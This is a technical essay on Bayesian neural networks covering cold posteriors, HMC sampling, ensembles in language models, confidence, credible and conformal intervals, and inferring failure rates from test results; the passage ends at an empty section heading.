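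In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran full HMC on the same two architectures. On CIFAR-10, they used 40,960 training images and three chains, from which they kept 720 samples. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a gradient over the whole training set. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, and it ran on 512 specialised chips. This is impractical for ordinary use, but it provides a reference for methods that need less computation. The table gives each method's test accuracy and how often its top class matched HMC's. HMC's own agreement rate compares one chain with the other two.

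| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One network, SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Langevin dynamics with mini-batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On clean images, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 outperformed every alternative tested. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures tried. The ensemble's predictions were also closer to HMC's than the Gaussian approximation's were, even though ensembles have a reputation for being non-Bayesian.

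Izmailov and colleagues traced the earlier result mainly to data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Augmented training gets more information out of each image, but the likelihood still counts the image once. A sharper posterior makes up for the undercounting. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared.

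Wenzel and colleagues' single ResNet-20, trained by SGD with augmentation on all 50,000 images, reached 92.2%. The setups differ too much to compare the results directly, but someone who wants an accurate classifier would still choose augmentation, which leaves no clean likelihood from which to derive a posterior.

Another proposed cause of the effect is data curation. If a dataset contains only images on which several people agreed, each label is worth more than one observation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites evidence that curation explains only part of the effect, and says that the conditions in which the effect appears are hard to identify. Duffield and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with several methods. Sharpening helped the Gaussian approximations a lot and the samplers very little, so in that experiment the effect came mostly from crude approximation.

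### Did the sampler reach the posterior?

In the online post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that Izmailov and colleagues never sampled the true posterior. He cites their own convergence check, the statistic $\hat R$, which compares the variation among samples pooled from all chains with the average variation within one chain. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the networks' predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most values for the weights were small, but some were very large.

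Bushnaq points out that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement about predictions isn't enough to show that the chains sampled it correctly. Simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, so a correct sampler should spend correspondingly more time on them. He suspects that the chains moved quickly between regions and sampled the small ones, which generalise poorly, too often.

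I'd separate what he observes from how he explains it.

Some of the difference between the chains in weight space is unavoidable, because two chains can stay indefinitely in regions that differ only in the order of the hidden units. Sommer and Rügamer consider weight-space diagnostics uninformative for networks for this reason, though they warn that checks on predictions can give misleadingly good results.

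The proposed mechanism is harder to accept. HMC's accept-or-reject rule ensures that a chain moving freely between regions spends the right share of its time in each, so fast hopping would be a sign that the sampler is working. The likelier failure is that every chain stays in the part of weight space it found first and misses a larger part elsewhere. Izmailov and colleagues concede that no diagnostic can rule this out.

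In the paper, Bayesian averaging did better than SGD on clean images, by six percentage points, and worse only on the more heavily corrupted ones. Bushnaq is therefore also wrong to start from the claim that the paper shows it generalising worse than SGD, which he thinks impossible for a true posterior. Even a perfect sampler could do worse than SGD on the more heavily corrupted images.

### When the inputs shift

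Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain that failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In the most striking case, heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average classified 44% correctly and the MAP network 69%, although the average was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. Those pixels have the value zero, so the weights that multiply them never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats those weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior sample therefore has random values for those weights, while the MAP estimate under a zero-mean Gaussian prior sets them to zero, where the prior is densest.

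Suppose noise raises 100 of these corner pixels to 0.5, and a hidden unit connects to all of them. If the prior standard deviation is 0.45, the value used in the HMC runs on CIFAR-10, the unit's input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2.2 across posterior samples. Averaging over the samples doesn't cancel these changes, because the layers that follow are non-linear. In the MAP network, the unit's input doesn't change.

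This can also happen with pixels that aren't black. If two inputs are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the prior determines the difference. The same team proves that any linear dependence among the inputs leaves some combination of weights unconstrained by the data.

The damage was widespread in their tests. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, averaging under a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing on brightened and foggy images, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the average was nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP network. Sharpening the posterior helped with some kinds of noise and hurt with others.

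None of this contradicts Bayes' rule. Under the Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as any other, and the training data provide no evidence about this, so the same is true under the posterior. A person who knows that corners are irrelevant has a different prior. Izmailov and colleagues built one, with a small variance for the first-layer weights in directions where the training data don't vary, and it made the average more robust. MAP estimation gets the benefit even with the usual prior, because that prior happens to peak at zero.

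### Sampling today

Computing costs have fallen a good deal since the HMC experiments. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes roughly as long as the initial training, provided that each chain starts from a trained network. Their paper collects results from several groups:

| Network | Parameters | Compared with | Log loss, baseline | Log loss, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
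| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One network with averaged weights | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Accuracy barely changed in the first two rows (0.90 to 0.91, and unchanged at 0.77), so the improvement is in the predicted probabilities. These are selected examples in a paper that advocates sampling, and the networks are small by current standards.

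Using the samples now takes more computation than drawing them. Each prediction needs one run of the network per sample, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a single network. Sommer and Rügamer want methods that compress many samples into a few. They also accept that nobody can guarantee convergence within a realistic computing budget, and they defend sampling as a better approximation, not an exact method.

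The largest example comes from Duffield and colleagues, who took the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned only its last attention layer, 218 million parameters, on science textbooks. They trained one version with ordinary SGD. Another consisted of ten copies, each trained with the added noise that makes the result a posterior sample. They tested both versions on 100 scientific statements with the last word removed, and on the same statements translated into Samoan, which the textbooks don't contain. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the Samoan statements.

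| | Detection (AUROC) | Log loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning, entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned model, entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten samples, entropy of the average | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Ten samples, disagreement only | 0.95 | 4.4 |

Disagreement between the samples separated the languages best, as the split into two kinds of uncertainty would predict. An English sentence can have many reasonable endings, which raises the entropy even when the model isn't missing any knowledge. But the ten samples predicted the English words less well than the single model, and kept only about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Samoan is also easy to detect. Because the comparison is with one model, it can't show how much of the gain came from sampling and how much from having ten copies. A single long chain did not improve detection, and Duffield and colleagues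 suspect that it never left one region of the posterior.

### One pass over the data

Most of these gains come from networks that see the same examples many times. Language models mostly don't, and Aitchison argues that for them Bayesian averaging should bring no improvement in overfitting or calibration. His argument has four steps:

1. What one wants to minimise is the population loss, but the process that generates the data is unknown.
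2. A Bayesian minimises the expected population loss, averaged over the posterior for the unknown process. The prediction that does this is the posterior predictive distribution.
3. In a single pass, every new example comes from the true process, and the current weights don't depend on it. Its gradient is therefore, on average, the gradient of the population loss.
4. So ordinary maximum likelihood training in one pass pursues the same objective as the Bayesian average, without a posterior.

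Step 3 fails on a second pass, because the weights have already adapted to each example.

The argument is right about the direction of training, but the direction doesn't determine how far training gets with the data it has. In the example of three passed tests, we can write the pass rate as a log-odds, start at a rate of 0.5, and take one gradient step per test. Each step is unbiased in Aitchison's sense. With a learning rate of 0.1 the final estimate is 0.54, with 1 it is 0.76, and with 10 it is 0.99. The Bayesian average under the Beta(2,2) prior is 0.71. All of these procedures have the same objective, but they give different estimates because there are only three tests. Aitchison's guarantee requires small steps, and training with small steps takes a lot of data.

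Pretraining uses a lot of data, and pretrained models are well calibrated on the next token. Whether averaging over parameters can still add anything is an empirical question, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the best evidence so far.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A calibrated model can still have more to learn. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but ignores the barometer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated model's average log loss is the entropy that no model could remove plus the information in the input that the model fails to use, which they call epistemic uncertainty. When they recalibrated 45 public language models, the log loss fell by less than 0.34%. This supports Aitchison on calibration,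 and it means that nearly all the remaining reducible loss comes from something other than miscalibration.

An ensemble can reveal some of it. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and E the irreducible loss. Then

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

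The visible part is the reduction in error from combining the members. If one averages their log probabilities, this reduction depends only on how much the members disagree, so one can compute it without knowing the right answers. The invisible part is the error that remains after combining them.

For example, let the true probability of rain be 0.5 and let two models predict 0.8 and 0.6. Their average excess loss is 0.122. Averaging their log probabilities gives a combined forecast of 0.71, whose excess loss is 0.097. The difference of 0.025, a fifth of the average excess loss, is the only part that appears as disagreement between the models. Their disagreement doesn't show that both forecasts are too high.

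A posterior has the same limitation, because it only distributes probability among the settings of one model family. In the earlier example of a single pass rate fitted to two kinds of task, with true rates of 90% and 30%, the posterior concentrates around 0.6 until all plausible settings agree. Drawing more samples from it cannot reveal the excess loss of about 0.205 per task, because the prior gave no probability to a model with two rates. For a language model, the corresponding error comes from its limited size.

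Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how both parts change with size, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 settings of small models that they trained themselves. Some groups were the same model trained from different random seeds. Others paired similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Both parts fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

| | Scales as | Reduction from a tenfold larger model |
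|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (visible) | N to the power −0.08 to −0.20 | 17% to 37% |
| Shared error (invisible) | N to the power −0.17 to −0.33 | 32% to 53% |

In every family, the error shared by ensemble members fell faster with size than the rest of the reducible loss, so ensembles could detect a larger share of that loss at larger sizes. For the Qwen pairs, the exponents imply that an ensemble that detects 20% of the reducible loss at one size would detect about 26% at ten times that size.

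The shares are less certain than the trend in disagreement because they depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. For some plausible values of E, the visible share hardly rises. Members trained on the same data can also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to size, so the invisible part isn't due only to the limits of the model family.

Under textbook conditions, a posterior's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D as the number of observations D grows. In the small models, disagreement between training runs changed little with more data once there were about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This is a reason to be careful about reading the spread between runs as the width of a posterior, though it doesn't contradict the theory, because networks violate the textbook conditions.

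The one-pass argument mostly holds up if the only aim is low loss on ordinary text. Most of the ensembles still had higher loss than one larger model with the same total budget, although the gap narrowed with size, and the fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually do better. Some ensembles already did better on specialised text such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where disagreement can be several times higher. An ensemble also provides a measure of disagreement among its members. In the larger public models, this disagreement identified the passages with the most reducible loss better than the entropy of a single model did. Aitchison's argument is about overfitting and calibration, and gives no substitute for that signal.

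### Ensembles that share a history

Pretraining a large model several times is expensive, so most practical methods start from one pretrained model and vary it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested what this costs by training small models together for part of the run and then letting them continue separately on the same data in different orders. If the shared part was a fraction s of the run, the share of disagreement lost was about

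$$0.857 \times s^{0.445}$$

Ensemble members that separated halfway through training disagreed 63% less than fully independent runs, and those that separated after 90% of training disagreed 82% less. Varying only a small add-on to the weights, as LoRA does, cut the remaining disagreement by a further factor of two to four. A penalty that forced members to differ raised disagreement, but it made each member worse by nearly as much as the combination gained.

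The Laplace approximation also covers only parameter values near those of one trained network. The ten sampled copies of Llama 3 shared all of their pretraining and differed in a single layer. They could still distinguish Samoan from English, but close agreement among such copies is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because most of the errors they could make come from what they share.

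## Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Researchers often summarize posterior samples with an interval, such as the range containing the middle 95% of them. A frequentist can also put a 95% interval around an estimate. The two intervals look alike on a plot, but the 95% means something different in each.

### What the 95% refers to

A confidence interval comes from a rule that turns any dataset D into a lower end l(D) and an upper end u(D). It is a 95% rule if

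$$P_{D \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big(l(D) \le \theta \le u(D)\big) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The probability attached to a confidence interval is over the datasets that a fixed θ could produce. The coverage of the rule for computing the interval is the share of these datasets whose interval contains θ. Once the data are observed, nothing random remains, and the interval either contains θ or doesn't.

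For a credible interval the data stay fixed and θ is uncertain:

$$P_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big(l \le \theta \le u\big) = 0.95$$

A 95% credible interval contains θ with a probability of 95%, given the model and a prior. Many intervals meet this condition. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, describes the two usual choices, which are to cut 2.5% of the posterior from each end or to take the shortest interval that holds 95%.

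A point estimate determines neither a confidence interval nor a credible interval. Four passes in five tests and 800 passes in 1,000 both give a maximum likelihood estimate of 0.8, but the exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.28 to 0.99 and 0.774 to 0.824. Likewise, trained weights alone do not show how much they would change if the network were trained on a new dataset, or how much posterior probability lies on other weights. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, gives this as the reason large networks trained by maximum likelihood cannot express model uncertainty.

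Three tests are enough to show that a credible interval need not have 95% coverage. After three passes out of three, the exact confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 0.29 to 1. The credible interval under the Beta(2,2) prior, with 2.5% cut from each end, runs from 0.36 to 0.96. For any assumed pass rate, one can work out all four possible results and count how often each kind of interval contains that rate:

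| True pass rate | Coverage, 95% confidence interval | Coverage, 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.97% | 0% |

The confidence interval contains the true pass rate more often than it has to, because three tests have so few possible results. The credible interval never contains 0.99, even after three passes. The Bayesian calculation is still correct. If true pass rates are drawn from the Beta(2,2) prior, the interval contains them exactly 95% of the time, and that prior gives rates above 0.96 a probability of only about 0.5%.

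The same thing happens when a network learns to output a posterior. In a one-parameter synthetic example, *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) found that, for a wide range of parameter values, 90% credible intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time.

It is also easy for a method to have correct average coverage without learning anything from the data. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that a method that always returns the prior passes this check perfectly. For the pass rate, such a method would report the interval 0.09 to 0.91 whatever the test results were.

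### Berger's two observations

A valid confidence level can also be a poor description of the data in hand. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, retells an example that he and Robert Wolpert published in 1988. Two independent observations each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal chance. The rule is to report their average if they differ, and the first observation minus 1 if they agree. If θ is 10, there are four equally likely pairs:

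| Observations | Reported θ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 11 and 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 11 and 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 9 and 9 | 8 | No |

The rule is right in 75% of repetitions, whatever the value of θ. But 75% doesn't describe how certain one can be about θ after seeing the data. Someone who sees 9 and 11 can be certain that θ is 10, because no other value produces both, while someone who sees 11 twice knows only that θ is 10 or 12.

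A Bayesian conditions on the data, so the posterior probability that the report is correct is 100% when the observations differ. When they agree, the probability depends on the prior. It is 50% if 10 and 12 were equally probable beforehand, and 25% if 12 was three times as probable as 10.

Frequentists disagree about the 75%. Berger, who favours conditioning, calls it correct but silly once the data are known, and says a frequentist can avoid it without a prior. The observations agree half the time whatever θ is, so whether they agree is no evidence about θ. A frequentist can therefore count the repetitions where they agree separately from those where they differ. The rule is right in half of the first group and all of the second, and both figures are ordinary frequencies.

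Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, replies that the example is rigged because the possible values of the data depend on θ. A lucky pair therefore reveals θ by deduction, which doesn't happen in regular problems such as estimating the mean of a bell curve. He also denies that the rule is a proper confidence interval, partly because the calculation of 75% assigns probabilities to θ. I find this unconvincing, since the table above holds θ at 10 and counts datasets. The example is extreme, as he says, but the choice of which repetitions to count also comes up in ordinary work. Berger adapts a case from the statistician David Cox, in which an employee is randomly given either a new instrument with variance 1 or an old one with variance 3. The average variance is 2, but the employee knows which instrument is in use and therefore whether its variance is 1 or 3.

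A confidence interval also depends on the plan of the experiment. Berger describes two scientists who run an experiment together and get nine successes and three failures. One had planned to take 12 observations, the other to stop at the third failure. If the true success rate were 0.5, the chance of at least nine successes would be 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second. So a one-sided 95% confidence interval includes 0.5 for the first scientist and excludes it for the second. Their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, so with the same prior they have the same credible interval. Berger thinks the scientists' intentions shouldn't matter. A frequentist can answer that the plan changes how often a procedure makes mistakes, which is what a confidence level measures.

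### When the two intervals agree

With enough data, a 95% credible interval is often very nearly a 95% confidence interval. Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, as the data grow, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, whose width matches the spread of that estimate over repeated datasets.

This happens because the log-likelihood is a sum of n terms, so it grows with n, while the log prior stays the same size. The Laplace approximation therefore becomes more accurate as n grows. Its variance is close to 1/(nI), where I, the Fisher information, is the average curvature of the log loss for one observation. For a pass rate, I is 1/(θ(1−θ)). With 800 passes in 1,000 tests, this gives a standard deviation of 0.0126. The exact confidence interval runs from 0.774 to 0.824, and the credible interval under the Beta(2,2) prior runs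 from 0.773 to 0.823.

*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists the theorem's conditions. The model must be correct, and there must be one best parameter setting with positive curvature in every direction around it. The prior must be continuous near that setting and give it some weight. Neural networks violate the requirements of a correct model and positive curvature.

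### Redundant weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls such models singular. Their Fisher information matrix has zero eigenvalues, so the loss doesn't curve in some directions, and no Gaussian approximates the posterior. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), the matrix is degenerate in feedforward ReLU networks at every non-trivial setting of the weights. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units is enough to cause this.

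Even a network with two weights in series, $f(x) = abx$, can have a posterior that no ellipse approximates well. If the true function is zero, the network matches it exactly whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so the best settings form a cross in the $(a, b)$ plane. The posterior concentrates on this cross as data accumulate.

Suppose the weights a and b each have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, and the data are observations at x = 1 with an average of zero and noise of standard deviation 1. The 95% credible interval for a is about ±1.13 after 1,000 observations and still about ±0.85 after a million, when a regular parameter would have an interval of ±0.002. The interval for the product ab, which determines the predictions, is about that narrow. An interval for a prediction may therefore be useful even though an interval for a single weight is nearly meaningless.

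Watanabe measures the effect by the volume of weights whose expected loss is within t of the minimum. As t shrinks, this volume falls like $t^\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular one can have a much smaller λ. In the example, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and the excess loss is measured as $(ab)^2$. This loss is at most 0.0001 on 5.6% of the square of possible weights, compared with 0.008% for a regular model with excess loss $a^2 + b^2$. Watanabe's theory uses λ to predict how accurate Bayesian predictions are, including for singular models, but the textbook intervals come from a different theory.

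Frequentist confidence intervals also lose their usual basis, the assumption that the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian in large samples. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that in multilayer networks the estimate does not follow a Gaussian even in the limit of infinite data, because the Fisher information matrix degenerates.

### The right centre and the wrong width

The second condition that fails is that the model be correct. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that, if an otherwise regular model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a bell curve whose centre approaches θ*, the parameter that brings the model closest to the truth. But the curve's width comes from the curvature of the wrong model's log-likelihood, while the spread of the maximum likelihood estimate follows the corrected formula for misspecified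 models. The two widths generally differ, so credible intervals are generally not confidence intervals, however much data there is.

A model may assume noise of standard deviation 1 when the true noise has standard deviation σ. After n observations, its 95% credible interval for the mean has a half-width of $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, but a valid 95% confidence interval needs $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

| True noise σ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
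|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 16% |

The number of observations cancels, so these figures are the same for a hundred observations and for a billion.

Frequentists can correct the width by estimating the spread from the data, and Bayesians can correct it by flattening the posterior. With σ = 2, raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 gives the right width. In the experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, the opposite change, sharpening the posterior, improved predictions. A single power can only rescale the whole posterior, so with many parameters it will generally leave some directions too narrow and others too wide. Even a corrected interval covers θ* rather than the truth. In the earlier example of two kinds of task, it would be a valid interval around 0.6.

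### Measured coverage

These theorems don't show how badly real networks do, so researchers have measured it by counting how many held-out outcomes, or values of a known function, fall inside the intervals for a network's predictions. They can't check intervals for the weights, because there are no true weights to compare them with.

*A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) predicted how sand responds to simulated repeated loading. Its single-network results are medians over five retrained configurations.

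| Method | Measured coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| One Bayesian network | 97% |
| One member of an ensemble | 67% |
| The whole ensemble | 95% |

Coverage for single ensemble members ranged from 55% to 77%. Pooling the members widens the interval to account for differences between their predictions, and here that raised coverage to the stated level.

*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) reports much worse coverage. Sheinkman and Wade fitted networks to noisy samples of a wavy one-dimensional function and compared HMC with a variational method that gives each weight an independent Gaussian. HMC predicted more accurately, but its intervals for the true function were too narrow, and more so in wider networks. When they trained on the middle of the input range and tested outside it, the coverage of the HMC intervals was almost zero.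 They suspect that the sampler failed to explore the whole posterior, in which case the fault may lie in the approximation. They also call this test extreme and didn't expect any model to pass it.

*Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) cites earlier findings that 95% credible intervals from neural networks generally contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Frequentist intervals based on the jackknife, which works out how predictions would change if one left out training examples, tend instead to be wider than necessary.

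### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without a correct likelihood, a prior or a posterior. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Train any model on part of the data and set aside N labelled cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly the model did on a case, such as the size of its error, or one minus the probability it gave to the correct class.
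3. Sort the N calibration scores and take the one at position (N+1)(1−δ), rounded up, where δ is the error rate one will accept. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, report every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The reported set contains the correct answer if the score takes one of the first 950 places, which has a probability of 95%. The argument depends only on the ranking, so it holds even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor network produces larger sets.

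With a threshold of 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox" gets the set {dog, wolf}. An image with a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes gets an empty set, even though the network is less certain about it than about the first image.

The guarantee is an average, as in Berger's example. If 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, coverage of 99% on the easy ones and 79% on the hard ones averages to 95%. If the score is the size of the error, every interval has the same width, so hard cases will typically get less coverage than easy ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. One can calibrate separately within known groups if each has enough labelled cases.

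The average is also over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases, about 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%. With 19 cases, the threshold is the largest score, and one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 85.4%.

The conformal guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of them all is equally probable. A shift in the data breaks this. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees during calibration, which gives 95% intervals of about ±3.9 degrees. If the standard deviation doubles after deployment, coverage falls to 67%, and the procedure can't detect the change until new labels arrive. Conformal intervals also cover outcomes rather than θ, so they can't replace a confidence interval for a parameter.

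### Hybrids

Conformal prediction can use scores computed from a Bayesian network's averaged predictions. The prior and the posterior then affect the size of the prediction sets, but the coverage guarantee is the same as for any other model.

*Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* presents FreB, a method for correcting credible intervals. FreB uses labelled examples to learn how often the intervals contain the true value, for each value it could take. It then reshapes the posterior so that the values where it exceeds a threshold form a valid confidence interval. In the one-parameter example, coverage was close to 90% for every true value. The method requires many examples with known parameters, which a physics simulator can supply but which don't exist for a network's weights.

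PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior and a posterior but give a frequentist guarantee about a model's error rate. Let p be a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the N training examples, and q any distribution chosen afterwards. With a probability of at least 1−δ over training sets, every q satisfies

$$R(q) \le r(q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where R is the true error rate, averaged over weights drawn from q, and r is the same average on the training set. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.03 if the divergence is 100 and 0.22 if it is 5,000. The prior doesn't have to express anyone's belief. A badly chosen p makes the bound loose but not false.

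*Variational bagging* (2025) also addresses credible intervals that have the wrong width when the model is misspecified. It combines approximate posteriors fitted to resampled copies of the dataset, so the spread between those posteriors helps set the intervals' width.

*TabMGP* (2025) uses a pretrained transformer that predicts table entries to build a distribution for the parameters of simpler models, such as linear regression. In 30 setups with 293 parameters in total, most methods' 95% intervals had coverage near 95%, although the classical Bayesian posterior tended to fall short in logistic regression. The paper counted a method as best for a parameter if it had the narrowest interval among those that reached 95% coverage, or if it came closest when none did. TabMGP was best for 152 parameters and the classical posterior for 37.

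Bayesian networks can also benefit from frequentist practice. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked why Bayesian networks were worse than the best frequentist methods at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They suspected that the frequentist methods did better because they trained on examples of such inputs, not because of anything in frequentist theory. The simplest of their four remedies adds a class, "none of these", and labels the unfamiliar examples with it. The likelihood is still an ordinary classification likelihood, so Bayes' rule applies as before. With this training, the Bayesian networks matched or beat a recent frequentist baseline. In a synthetic example, they were also less overconfident far from all the training data than a single network with the frequentist training.

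## From test results to claims about risk

A developer about to release a learned system usually wants to know how often it will fail. Suppose the system passes all 300 independent tests drawn from the same source as its future uses. Let f be its failure rate, the probability that it fails on one use. The likelihood is $(1-f)^{300}$. As with three passes out of three, the maximum likelihood estimate is the extreme value, here f = 0, and the MAP estimate under a uniform prior is the same.

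If a system passes 300 tests in a row, the maximum likelihood estimate of its failure probability is zero. This estimate summarizes the tests accurately but is a bad forecast, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time and get the same estimate.

A frequentist can report an upper bound instead. If f were 1%, a run of 300 passes would have a probability of only 4.9%. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

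$$(1-f)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

For n clean tests, the bound is close to 3/n.

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior for f is Beta(1,301). Its mean is 1/302, or 0.33%, and 95% of its probability lies below 0.99%. The two 0.99% figures are nearly equal, but only the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this system, and it depends on the uniform prior.

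### A thousand further uses

Suppose the system will now run 1,000 more times. Given f, the probability of no failure is $(1-f)^{1000}$, and the answer depends heavily on what one does about f:

| Treatment of f | Probability of 1,000 uses without failure |
|---|---|
| Plug in the MLE, or the MAP estimate under a uniform prior (0) | 100% |
| Plug in the uniform-prior posterior mean (0.33%) | 3.6% |
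| Average over the uniform-prior posterior | 23% |
| Average under Jeffreys' prior, which is densest near 0 and 1 | 48% |
| Average with half the prior on "never fails", half uniform | 99.7% |
| Frequentist 95% confidence interval | 0.005% to 100% |

The uniform-prior average is 301/1301, or about 23%. As in the three-test example, it is far above 3.6% because most of it comes from the possibility that the system is very good.

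A regulator can rely on the 0.99% bound without knowing or trusting anyone's beliefs. If the rule is to pass only systems with 300 clean tests, any system that fails more than 0.99% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing. But the bound applies to a single use. The corresponding bound for 1,000 uses, in the last row of the table, excludes almost nothing.

The 23% figure depends on the uniform prior, which puts 99% of its probability on failure rates above 1%. Few developers would believe that about a system they were ready to release. So neither 23% nor 48% is a neutral answer, although statisticians have proposed the priors behind both as ways of expressing ignorance.

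### Half the prior on "never fails"

A system that never fails passes 300 tests with probability 1. Under the uniform half of the prior, the average probability of 300 passes is 1/301. The tests therefore move the odds on "never fails" from 1:1 to 301:1, which gives the 99.7%. Even someone who gave "never fails" a prior probability of only 1% would forecast an 81% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 uses.

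Most of this jump comes from the other half of the prior, which favours high failure rates that the tests easily rule out. If that half instead puts all its weight on a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, 300 passes multiply the odds on "never fails" by only 1.35, and the forecast is 73%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warned in 2019 that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

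Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem by having the assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, then searching all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars. In the 300-test case, suppose the assessor will defend only a 50% probability that the system never fails. The worst prior then puts the other 50% on a failure rate of 0.18%, at which the system could well pass all 300 tests but would probably fail within the next 1,000 uses. Under that prior, the probability of 1,000 further uses without failure is 69%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the assessor states a probability that the failure rate is below some value, and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed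 to a feasible amount. The method protects against careless choices in the rest of the prior, but the assessor must still justify the 50%.

Some programs are small enough to prove correct, and a proof supports the claim that they have no faults. It is hard to see what could support that claim for a large neural network. A language model that samples from its full softmax distribution always has some chance of failing, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including the tokens of a disastrous answer. "Never fails" could at best mean that the failure rate is too small to matter, and 300 tests cannot distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in ten thousand.

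### Why testing runs out

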